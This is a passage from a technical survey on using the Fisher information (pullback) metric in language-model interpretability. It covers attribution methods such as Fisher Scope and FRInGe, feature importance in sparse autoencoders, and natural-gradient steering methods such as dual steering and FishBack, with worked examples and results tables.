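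Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, examined the shape of the plateau's edge. They rotated early hidden states towards single directions and mixtures of two directions, keeping the states' length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response in a late layer crossed a threshold. If the response depends on a quadratic form, these angles, suitably scaled, trace an ellipse, which is a superellipse with exponent 2. A larger exponent means that mixtures need a bigger push than a quadratic form fitted to the two pure directions would predict.

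The median exponent in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 for directions that separate matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.02 for random directions. Exponents for the matched-prompt directions also stayed above 2 in five other models, and when the response was measured as KL divergence instead of distance in a late layer.

The departure from a quadratic form is modest. At an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture has to go about 5% further than an ellipse would predict. The true figure could be higher, because the directions probably don't match the model's features perfectly. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents of 3 to 3.4, equivalent to about 12% to 15%. Their ellipses use measured thresholds rather than the metric at the starting state, so an exponent of 2 does not show that the local metric would have predicted where the plateau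 ends.

They interpret the higher exponents as a sign of error correction. On this view, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and later layers suppress the interference while staying sensitive to the features. A quadratic form has at most as many independent directions as the hidden state has dimensions, so it can't single out all of these features. They acknowledge other explanations for plateaus, including general robustness learned in training and a tendency of later layers to return unusual hidden states to the range that real text produces.

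Local sensitivity still partly indicates which directions matter. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) measured how quickly GPT-2's loss changes along the difference between two real hidden states. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed faster in these directions than in random ones, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real hidden states. Since Fisher information is an average of squared loss gradients, this suggests that G also assigns more length to differences between real hidden states than to random directions. The result does not show how well G predicts the effect of moving the full distance between two hidden states.

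## Attribution: which inputs and features move the prediction

Attribution methods score the parts of an input, or of a hidden state, by how much they contribute to a prediction. The usual approach is to choose one number from the output, such as the logit of the predicted token, and compute its gradient with respect to each input token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the first layer. A longer gradient means a small change to that embedding can change the logit more.

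A single logit describes only part of the prediction. To explain the whole next-token distribution, we could try differentiating the KL divergence between the predictions before and after a change to the input. But this divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes, so its gradient there is zero for every input token. The first informative term is the curvature, which is the pullback metric at the token's embedding:

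G_t = J_t^T H J_t

where J_t is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the embedding of token t. This gives a whole matrix per token, while attribution needs a single score. One option is to average the KL divergence over random changes of a small length ε, which gives ε²/2d times the trace of G_t, where d is the number of coordinates in the embedding. We can write the trace using the eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors u_i of H:

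tr(G_t) = Σ_i λ_i ‖u_i^T J_t‖²

Each term takes one backward pass, which covers all the input tokens at once.

### Fisher Scope

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep only the first term. Their method, Fisher Scope, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text and compute H from the predicted probabilities.
2. Find u_1, the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.
3. Hold u_1 constant and backpropagate the number u_1 · z to the input embeddings.
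4. Use the length of the gradient at each token as that token's score.

In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069 seconds. The scores have no sign, so they don't show which next tokens gained or lost probability. They also leave out λ_1, which is the same for every input token, so they rank tokens within one prediction but aren't comparable between predictions.

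Fisher Scope is most useful when several next tokens would be acceptable. When Llama-3.2 3B translated Dante's *Inferno*, the scores attributed "world" to "mondo", its literal counterpart. For a phrase that allowed many translations, the scores spread over several source words. Explaining a single logit would have meant choosing one translation arbitrarily.

A score that uses only the top eigenvector can miss important tokens. In the three-token model at z = (0, −0.752), H is diagonal with entries 0.90 and 0.36, so u_1 is (1, 0). Suppose z depends on only one embedding coordinate from each of two input tokens. Changing the first token's coordinate moves z along the first axis by half the change, and changing the second token's coordinate moves z along the second axis by the full change. Their Fisher Scope scores are 0.5 and 0, but their traces are 0.225 and 0.36, so the score completely misses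 the token with the larger average effect. Complete misses are probably rare in a real model, because changing an embedding usually moves z in many directions.

On 1,000 passages in Llama-3.2 1B, the leading eigenvector accounted for about 37% of the trace of H on average, and the first ten accounted for about 65%. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that using up to 256 eigenvectors improved the attributions only slightly.

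Fisher Scope also depends on the coordinates used for z. Changing them preserves the trace of G_t but not u_1 · z. Folding the final normalisation's learned scales into the unembedding matrix could therefore change the ranking of the input tokens without changing any prediction. Both the trace and the Fisher Scope score also depend on the coordinates of the embeddings, because they treat embedding changes of equal Euclidean length as equally large.

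### Testing the scores by removing tokens

Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models, using 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA and IWSLT2017. The models had to predict the last word of a story passage in LAMBADA and the last word of a German sentence's English translation in IWSLT2017. Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger fall suggests that the method found tokens the model relies on.

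They compared Fisher Scope with two standard methods, input × gradient and integrated gradients, and with two variants of their own. Semantic Scope backpropagates the correct word's logit. Temperature Scope backpropagates the length of z, which controls how sharply the prediction peaks. The table gives the fall in log-probability, summarised over the three removal levels.

| Model | Dataset | Better standard method | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
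|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | IWSLT | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | IWSLT | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | IWSLT | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
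| Qwen2.5 3B | IWSLT | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B | IWSLT | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | IWSLT | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

Fisher Scope beat the better standard method in 11 of the 12 rows, but usually by only 0.02 to 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that the best of their own methods, which they picked using the same results, won by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 rows. In four of those ten, the best method was Temperature Scope, which doesn't use H. Temperature Scope matched or beat Fisher Scope in every row for the Qwen models.

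The comparison with Semantic Scope is more informative, because the two methods differ only in the vector they project z onto. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 rows, although only Semantic Scope was given the word that the test would measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

Another, simpler explanation is that Semantic Scope and both standard methods explain the word's logit, while the test measures its log-probability. An input token that raises every logit equally gets a high score from the logit's gradient but changes no probability. H gives no weight to such shared shifts. When only two tokens are likely, u_1 points along w_1 − w_2, and Fisher Scope ranks the inputs exactly as the gradient of either token's log-probability would. Comparing Fisher Scope with that gradient would show whether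 the rest of the distribution adds anything, but Liu and colleagues don't do this.

The results also depend on how the tokens are removed. When padding tokens replaced them instead of zeros, one of the Scopes came first or tied for first in every row, including the one where integrated gradients had come first. But with padding, the gradient-based methods were almost indistinguishable on Gemma-3 1B, with falls of 0.80 or 0.81 on LAMBADA.

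### Integrating along a path of predictions

A gradient at one point can miss an input that matters, because the output may have stopped responding to small changes in that input. Integrated gradients addresses this by following a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. For each part of the input, it multiplies the gradient of a score by the change in that part at every step and adds up the results. These totals sum to the difference in score between the baseline and the actual input.

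The choice of baseline is a weakness. A common baseline for language models sets every embedding to zero, which no real text produces. Liu and colleagues found that gradients near this baseline were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, transformers' tendency to attend to the first few positions regardless of content. In their example, these gradients dominated the total and hid the word that mattered most.

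Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, choose a baseline prediction instead of a baseline input. Their default is the uniform distribution, which favours no class. They connect it to the actual prediction by the shortest Fisher–Rao path and place waypoints along that path. Starting from the actual input x, the method then looks for inputs whose predictions match the waypoints:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint.
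2. Solve (G + λI)v = g for v, where G is the pullback metric on the input and λ sets the damping.
3. Move x along −v, with one limit on the predicted KL divergence and another on the Euclidean length of the step.
4. Repeat for the next waypoint, and integrate the gradient of the target class's logit along the inputs visited.

If τ is the KL limit per step, the number of steps is the Fisher–Rao distance divided by √(2τ), rounded up. A nearly certain prediction among 1,000 classes is a distance of about 3.08 from the uniform prediction, so a limit of 0.01 nats would require 22 steps. The path may stop before it reaches the uniform prediction, and the scores then account only for the change in the logit up to that point.

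Martino and Tschiatschek tested the method on six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, but no language models, and compared it with ten other methods. Insertion scores measure how quickly confidence recovers as the highest-scoring pixels replace blurred ones, and deletion scores measure how quickly it falls as blurring removes those pixels. Magnitude-aligned scores (MAS) also reflect whether attribution sizes match the changes in confidence. FRInGe-B, a version that requires less computation, distinguishes only between the target class and all the others, so its metric has rank one and needs no repeated solving.

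| Measure | Classifier | FRInGe | FRInGe-B | Integrated gradients | BlurIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.443 | 0.577 |
| MAS insertion (higher is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.673 | 0.735 |
| MAS deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.359 | 0.276 |
| MAS deletion (lower is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.444 | 0.416 | 0.485 | 0.386 |
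| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.492 | 0.541 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.130 | 0.095 | 0.178 | 0.096 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.240 | 0.208 | 0.271 | 0.174 |

FRInGe had a higher MAS insertion score than all ten existing methods on five of the six classifiers. BlurIG, which integrates along a path of increasingly blurred images, had the best plain insertion and deletion scores of the ten. This may be partly because the tests also use blurring. Small changes to the image altered FRInGe's attributions less than those of integrated gradients on two classifiers, but more on the other four.

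It is unclear how much the Fisher metric itself contributes. FRInGe-B discards all distinctions among the other classes, yet it beat the full method on insertion, deletion and MAS deletion for five of the six classifiers. The full method also penalises rough, speckled changes to the image, and did worse on insertion and both MAS measures without those penalties. The main ablation doesn't include a Euclidean version with the same penalties, which would have isolated the effect of the metric.

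Applying the method to text would require different choices. Smoothing across neighbouring pixels has no obvious counterpart for word embeddings, and the path could pass through embeddings that match no token. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary is a strange baseline, since a language model with no useful context would still give "the" a higher probability than a rare name. Martino and Tschiatschek allow for other reference distributions and say that uses beyond images need separate validation.

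### Which features matter to the output

The same metric can score features inside the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state as a sum of feature directions v, each multiplied by an activation a. Setting one activation to zero changes the hidden state by Δh = −av, and the predicted KL divergence is

½ Δh^T G Δh = ½ a² v^T G v

Picozzi calls this the feature's Fisher cost. It is large if the feature is strongly active or the output is sensitive to its direction. In Pythia-410M, it ranked feature ablations almost exactly as the measured KL divergence did, and it matched that ranking more closely than activation size did. The 95% interval for the difference in rank correlation was 0.069 to 0.136. The ablations covered 57 features from one autoencoder at layer 12, on contexts he hadn't used to select the features.

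A feature that changes the output a great deal isn't necessarily selective. Selectivity means that most of the change falls on the tokens of interest, and Picozzi predicts it with the ratio

(q · Δh)² / (Δh^T G Δh)

where q is the concept covector for those tokens. The numerator is the square of the score from attribution patching, a standard method that multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient along its direction. The activation a cancels in the ratio, so a weakly active feature can rank as highly as a strongly active one.

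For example, in the three-token model at z = (0, −0.752), the gradient of the logit for "north" is q = (0, 2).

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in z when removed | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0, −0.1) |
| Change in the logit of "north" | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fisher cost | 0.0252 nats | 0.0018 nats |
| Selectivity ratio | 3.2 | 11.1 |

Attribution patching ranks A first because removing A has twice as much effect on "north" as removing B, but the ratio ranks B first because A also shifts probability between "east" and "west".

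Picozzi chose the tokens of interest for each feature on separate contexts, then removed the feature and compared both scores with three outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with selectivity ratio | Correlation with attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total probability change that fell on the chosen tokens | 0.935 | 0.506 |
| How often those tokens moved in the expected direction | 0.746 | 0.354 |
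| Absolute size of the effect | 0.525 | 0.987 |

Attribution patching is therefore still the better choice for finding features with a large effect on a target, and it doesn't require G. The ratio is better for finding features that affect the target but little else, which also matters when choosing what to steer.

The first row somewhat overstates the metric's benefit, because the outcome is a share of the total change and only one of the two predictors divides by an estimate of that total. Dividing the attribution-patching score by a measure of size that takes less compute, such as the feature's activation, might have narrowed the gap.

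### Dictionaries trained on the output

Picozzi scored the features of an already trained autoencoder. The metric could also influence which features an autoencoder learns. Standard training minimises the squared Euclidean distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that this loss measures reconstruction error in the Euclidean metric rather than the pullback metric.

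In the three-token model at the same state, a small reconstruction error along the first axis causes more than twice the KL divergence of an error of the same length along the second, but the standard loss penalizes both equally. An autoencoder with a limited number of features may therefore use some of them for large variations that hardly affect the output and leave out small ones that do affect it.

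In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the KL divergence between outputs instead of squared error. They replaced the hidden state with its reconstruction, ran it through the remaining layers and compared the resulting prediction with the original. The model's weights stayed frozen. For a small reconstruction error e, this loss is about ½ e^T G e, where G is the pullback metric, so training approximately minimises error in that metric without computing G. The KL loss also remains meaningful for large errors, where the quadratic approximation fails.

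The drawback is that the KL loss doesn't penalise errors in directions that don't affect the output. A reconstruction can differ greatly from the hidden state, and later layers may process it differently, as long as it produces nearly the same prediction. The features then show what is enough to reproduce the output, which may not be what the model represents at that layer.

Later work uses this method as a baseline. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the model to the autoencoder instead, and compares KL-trained autoencoders with standard ones at the same sparsity. Picozzi suggests weighting reconstruction errors directly by the local metric.

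In his own dictionary-learning experiment, he planted known features in Pythia-410M's hidden states and rescaled the updates to the feature directions using the second moments of the feature activations. The average match between learned and planted features, measured by absolute cosine, rose from 0.167 to 0.480 over three runs. This improvement isn't evidence for the KL metric, because the matrix of second moments comes from the geometry of the squared reconstruction error, not from the model's output distribution.

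### Importance and meaning

None of these scores identifies what a feature represents. If we swapped the names "east" and "west" in the three-token model without changing the vectors, H and every score computed from it would stay the same. Picozzi also notes that a feature can have a clear verbal description and little effect on the output.

A feature's importance also depends on the context, though its meaning may stay the same. In the earlier example of a model choosing between "father" and "uncle", a gender feature would have a small Fisher norm, even if it represented gender well.

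Connecting the metric to meaning therefore requires information from outside it. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, get this from groups of sentences. They took 1,800 prompts, such as one about a doctor prescribing antibiotics, and gave each 10 paraphrases and 64 versions with different content, such as a nurse prescribing pain medication. For each prompt, they average the metric over a sample of the paraphrases to get F_same, and over a sample of the altered versions to get F_changed. They then look for directions v that maximise

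v^T F_changed v / v^T (F_same + εI) v

where ε is a small constant, and keep the leading ones, usually 16.

A high ratio means that the output is more sensitive to v after the altered sentences than after the paraphrases, not that altering the content moves the hidden state along v. A direction could also score highly because the altered sentences leave the model less certain when choosing between particular next tokens. Tanvir and Zhong therefore rely on separate tests to connect the directions with meaning.

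One test replaced part of a prompt's hidden state with the corresponding part of another sentence's hidden state and measured the change in the prediction. The figures are averages over three groups of sentences in each of seven language models, at layer 10.

| Part replaced | Source of the replacement | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 directions | Paraphrase | 0.003 |
| The 16 directions | Altered version | 3.790 |
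| Everything else | Altered version | 2.040 |

The 16 directions had a larger effect than all the others combined in every model and group, though the smallest gap was only 0.010 nats. Much of the effect still came from the other directions. The test also favours the method, because the method chose the directions for their influence on the output, which is what the test measured.

The same caution applies to the comparison with an earlier method that uses the covariance of hidden-state movements. For each method, Tanvir and Zhong calculated the ratio of the KL divergence caused by altered versions to that caused by paraphrases. This ratio was about 1.2 to 1.4 times higher for the Fisher directions, depending on the language model. Fisher directions estimated from different samples of sentences also agreed slightly better than those from the earlier method, with distances between them 2%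 to 5% smaller.

A retrieval test avoids the circularity by comparing hidden states directly. For each prompt, the task was to use cosine similarity to pick an unseen paraphrase from among five altered versions.

| Representation | Paraphrase ranked first |
|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 87.3% |
| 16 Fisher directions | 88.5% |
| 16 covariance directions | 79.1% |
| 16 random directions | 80.3% |

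The Fisher directions clearly beat the other two sets of 16, but improved on the full hidden state by only about one percentage point. They evidently keep most of the information needed to tell a paraphrase from a change of content. This comparison doesn't show which of the 16, if any, represents the doctor's profession or the drug, because the sentence groups record only whether the content changed.

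## Choosing a steering direction that disturbs other predictions least

Steering means changing a hidden state while the model runs, so that its output expresses more or less of a concept. Many changes to the hidden state raise a concept score by the same amount, but they affect the rest of the prediction differently. With the pullback metric, we can fix the increase in the score and look for the change that causes the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction.

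### The constrained problem

For a small step δ, the score changes by q · δ, where q is the concept covector, and the KL divergence is about ½ δ^T G δ. If we want the score to change by ρ, the problem is to

minimise ½ δ^T G δ subject to q · δ = ρ

A Lagrange multiplier ν removes the constraint. We look for the point where the derivatives of

½ δ^T G δ − ν(q · δ − ρ)

with respect to δ and ν are both zero. The derivative with respect to δ gives Gδ = νq, so δ = νG^-1 q. Substituting this into the constraint gives ν = ρ / (q^T G^-1 q). The best step and its predicted KL divergence are therefore

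δ* = ρ G^-1 q / (q^T G^-1 q)

KL ≈ ρ² / (2 q^T G^-1 q)

The best direction is G^-1 q, the natural-gradient direction. It doesn't depend on ρ, which only sets the length of the step.

Replacing G with the identity gives δ = ρq/‖q‖², which is Euclidean steering along q. It reaches the required score with the shortest step in the model's coordinates. Adding a probe's weight vector to a hidden state, the type mismatch described earlier, therefore solves the same problem but measures the step by Euclidean length instead of by G.

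In the three-token model at z = (−2, −0.752), "west" has a probability of 0.954, "north" 0.029 and "east" 0.017. Suppose we want to shift the prediction from "west" towards "east" without affecting "north". The coordinate z₁ is half the log-odds of "east" over "west", so we can use it as the score, with q = (1, 0). To raise it by 0.1, the Euclidean step is (0.1, 0) and the natural-gradient step is (0.1, −0.048). The Euclidean step has a predicted KL divergence of 0.00047 nats, 38% more than the 0.00034 nats of the natural-gradient step. The Euclidean step lowers the logit of "west" but not that of "north", so the probability of "north" rises by about a tenth of its value. The natural-gradient step also lowers the logit of "north", by just enough to keep its probability the same to first order.

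If some directions have zero length, G has no inverse. Wang and colleagues then use the pseudo-inverse, which is valid as long as q has no component along those directions. If q does have such a component, some step along them changes the score while the KL divergence stays zero to second order. This can't happen when the score is a smooth function of the next-token probabilities, but it can when the score comes from a probe (a classifier trained to detect the concept from hidden states), because the probe may use information that the next-token prediction doesn't.

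### Dual steering

At the final layer, G equals H, and Hδ is the change in the dual coordinates w̄. The condition Hδ = νq therefore means that the best small step moves w̄ along q. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for steps of any size.

They assume a linear probe β that gives the probability of the concept as σ(β · z + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. Fixing the concept's probability then means fixing β · z at some value c. If a state ẑ has the smallest KL divergence from the starting prediction among all states with β · z = c, then for some number t

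w̄(ẑ) = w̄(z₀) + tβ

The proof uses the gradient of the KL divergence from the prediction at z₀ to the prediction at z. With respect to z, this gradient is w̄(z) − w̄(z₀). At the minimum, no movement that keeps β · z fixed can lower the divergence, so the gradient must be a multiple of β. Adding β to w̄ also avoids the type mismatch, because w̄ is the gradient of the log-normaliser and is therefore a covector, like β.

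Part of the total KL divergence comes from the change we want. To separate this part from the side effects, Park and colleagues group tokens into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt". Other tokens, such as "friend", are neutral. They call a prediction concept-factorizable if the odds within every pair are the same, so that "father" is as many times likelier than "mother" as "uncle" is than "aunt". We can then describe the prediction with two distributions: P^W, over the two values of the concept, and P^Z, over the pairs and the neutral tokens. The KL divergence splits accordingly:

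KL(p₀ ‖ p) = m₀ KL(P^W₀ ‖ P^W) + KL(P^Z₀ ‖ P^Z)

where m₀ is the probability that the pairs have in total at the start. Fixing the concept's probability fixes the first term, so minimising the total also minimises the second term, which is the off-target KL.

The three-token model meets this condition because it has only one pair, "west" and "east". The table compares the two methods at the point where "west" and "east" have become equally likely.

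| | Euclidean steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|
| State | (0, −0.752) | (0, −1.414) |
| Probability of "north" | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Off-target KL (nats) | 0.038 | 0 |
| KL from old to new prediction (nats) | 0.624 | 0.586 |
| KL from new to old prediction (nats) | 1.249 | 1.287 |

Most of the divergence comes from changing the concept itself and is unavoidable. The total divergence differs by only 6% between the methods, even though Euclidean steering more than triples the probability of "north" and dual steering leaves it unchanged.

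Euclidean steering does better in the last row, which reverses the order of the two predictions. In that order, the weight on the concept term is the pairs' probability *after* the change, so moving probability from the pairs to neutral tokens reduces the weight and can lower the total. Park and colleagues give this as the reason Euclidean steering leaks probability to unrelated tokens.

Real predictions are unlikely to be exactly concept-factorizable, since one verb may suit a new ending better than another verb does. Wang and colleagues also point out that the condition can hold at the starting state and fail as soon as the state moves. The condition matters for the guarantee about off-target KL, but not for the result that the best state lies along β in dual coordinates.

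### Steering away from a near-certain prediction

We can't simply add tβ to w̄ and look up the matching state, because the sum may lie outside the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, where no state exists. Park and colleagues instead follow the path in short steps:

1. Compute H at the current state.
2. Solve (H + αI)v = β for v.
3. Move z a fixed distance along v.
4. Repeat until the concept is as probable as required.

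They set α to 0.005 and solve for v with about 20 conjugate gradient iterations. For the language model, they keep the 20,000 most likely of about 262,000 tokens.

The undamped version (α = 0) fails when the model is nearly certain. In the earlier example of a state that allows only words like "father" and "uncle", H is nearly zero along the direction to "mother", so Hv = β has no usable solution. In dual coordinates, w̄ is almost at the edge of the hull and β points out of it. With damping, the first steps mostly follow the part of β along which H is nearly zero. This raises the probability of words like "mother", which increases H along the direction we need.

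The early steps can still cause side effects. At z = (−6, −0.752) in the three-token model, where "west" has a probability of 0.9994, keeping "north" constant requires lowering z₂ by 0.5 for each unit increase in z₁. With α = 0.005, the first step lowers z₂ by only 0.15 per unit, so "north" gains probability. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trained models. The actual change in w̄ was poorly aligned with β at first, improved over the next few steps, and then became less aligned as w̄ approached another part of the hull's edge.

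### Results at the final layer

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. For Gemma, the concepts included three verb endings and a switch from English to French words. They used only web text contexts where the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. For MetaCLIP-2, a fixed collection of images served as the vocabulary, and the concepts included colours, animals and vegetables.

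They compared the methods at equal concept probability, using the total probability of the pairs, the off-target KL, and the change in the ranking of off-target outcomes. Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better overall. For example, they steered a prompt ending in "to build and" toward the third-person verb ending. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to "to" along the way. When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog, Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of a cat *and* a dog the most probable image.

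Euclidean steering did well when the pairs' total probability stayed roughly constant. This can happen if the pairs start with almost all the probability and the steering direction raises their tokens' logits more than those of neutral tokens. The choice of direction also mattered. Park and colleagues computed the direction in two ways, as the difference in average hidden states or in average dual coordinates between contexts with and without the concept. With the difference in hidden states, Euclidean steering kept the off-target KL low for several concepts, although the ranking of off-target outcomes could still change substantially.

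This pattern fits the distinction between vectors and covectors. A difference between hidden states is a vector and can be added directly to a hidden state, but a difference between dual coordinates is a covector, so adding it to a hidden state is a type mismatch. The main results use the dual difference, which puts Euclidean steering at a disadvantage.

The theorem also requires every state with the same value of β · z to have the same concept probability. Park and colleagues found that this doesn't hold exactly. For a given value of β · z, states reached by dual steering usually had a lower concept probability than states from real text. So neither probe measured the concept as the theorem assumes, and the evidence for dual steering comes more from the measurements than from the theorem.

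### FishBack's comparison with other methods

Wang and colleagues' method, FishBack, steers at intermediate layers using the pullback metric G. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B with three verb changes: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They selected contexts by the same rule as Park and colleagues, with 50 per concept at each layer for GPT-2 and Llama and 100 for Qwen.

Each method had to bring the concept's probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that off-target KL could be compared at the same concept probability. Because a step rarely lands exactly on a target, the researchers searched between neighbouring steps for the point where the probability crossed the target, and measured the off-target KL there.

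The five baselines each scale a fixed direction. CAA uses the difference between average hidden states for two sets of examples, and ActAdd uses the difference for a single pair of prompts. ITI uses probes of attention heads, ReFT uses a trained intervention, and Representation Surgery uses a fitted affine transformation. Wang and colleagues also ran FishBack with the metric replaced by the identity, which gives Euclidean steering along a covector recomputed at every step. For each method, the table shows the median ratio of its off-target KL to FishBack's and the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower.

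| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Euclidean steering | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
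| Best of the five baselines in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The row for Euclidean steering isolates the effect of the metric. On GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, Euclidean steering came closer to FishBack than any of the five baselines, so part of FishBack's lead over those baselines probably comes from recomputing the covector for each context, which Euclidean steering also does. On Qwen3-8B, three of the five baselines came closer to FishBack than Euclidean steering did, so the 2.45 for that model overstates the improvement over existing methods.

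A case counts only if both methods reached the target, and some methods often failed to reach it. The next table gives the lowest and highest share of targets reached across all layers tested, including the deepest layers of the larger models.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishBack | 91–100% | 98–100% | 68–75% |
| Euclidean steering | 100% | 98–100% | 23–36% |
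| CAA | 67–100% | 56–87% | 52–55% |
| ActAdd | 13–97% | 29–53% | 46–52% |
| ITI | 71–100% | 39–56% | 41–46% |
| ReFT | 70–99% | 65–71% | 45–51% |
| Representation Surgery | 60–100% | 57–60% | 44–58% |

FishBack reached more targets than the baselines on both larger models. The exclusions probably make the weaker methods look better than they are, since ActAdd is compared only on the cases it could handle.

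The failures of Euclidean steering on Qwen3-8B are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues write that it moved too slowly along the concept to reach the higher targets. But the score rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length along q, and their procedure gives both methods the same component along q. Another possible cause is that the score rose without a corresponding change in the verb probabilities.

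### Why the advantage disappeared at deeper layers

FishBack lost nearly all of its advantage about three quarters of the way through the larger models. For each layer, the table shows the number of comparisons in which FishBack had a significantly lower off-target KL, out of up to 18 (three verb changes times six other methods). The last column gives the median cosine between q and the damped natural-gradient direction, (G + αI)^-1 q.

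| Model | Layer | Significant comparisons | Cosine with q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 14 of 16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 16 of 18 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 18 of 18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 10 of 18 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 1 of 18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18 of 18 | 0.76 |
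| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2 of 18 | 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a flatter metric, which leaves less to gain from correcting the direction. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where the condition number fell sixfold between layers 18 and 27, but not Llama-3-8B, where it was almost the same at layers 16 and 24.

They also found that, at the deepest layers of Llama and Qwen, FishBack's gains tended to be larger when the output was more sensitive to the concept direction (rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62, respectively). They don't explain why the correlation was −0.41 at GPT-2 Small's deepest layer.

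The step that FishBack applies may be part of the problem, because it isn't the natural-gradient step. Wang and colleagues found that the solved direction could have such a small component along q that reaching a target took impractically large steps. They therefore fix the applied direction's cosine with q at 0.5 in the larger models and 0.3 in GPT-2 Small, and take the rest from the part of the solved direction perpendicular to q.

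In the larger models, this moves the step further from q than the solved direction is. Let k be the ratio of the applied step's perpendicular part to its part along q, divided by the same ratio for the solved direction. Euclidean steering then has k = 0 and the solved direction has k = 1. Under the damped quadratic formula, the applied step's value exceeds the minimum by (k − 1)² times as much as the Euclidean step's value does, so the two steps are equal at k = 2 and the applied step is worse above that. The median cosines imply a k of about 2.5 at Llama's layer 24 and 3.1 at Qwen's layer 27.

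This can't be the whole explanation, because k is also about 2 at Llama's layer 16 and Qwen's layer 18, where FishBack still did well. The formula also gives the total KL of a small step, whereas the experiments measured off-target KL after many steps. Rerunning the experiments at the deepest layers with the solved direction itself would show how much the fixed mix matters.

### Predicting the advantage in advance

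Picozzi uses the damped natural-gradient direction without this adjustment. To predict its advantage over a Euclidean step, he compares what each costs for the same change in the score. For a direction u, the KL cost for a given squared change is proportional to

Π(u) = u^T G u / (q · u)²

The predicted advantage is Π(q) divided by Π((G + αI)^-1 q). In the three-token example above, without damping, this is 0.0945/0.0686, or 1.38.

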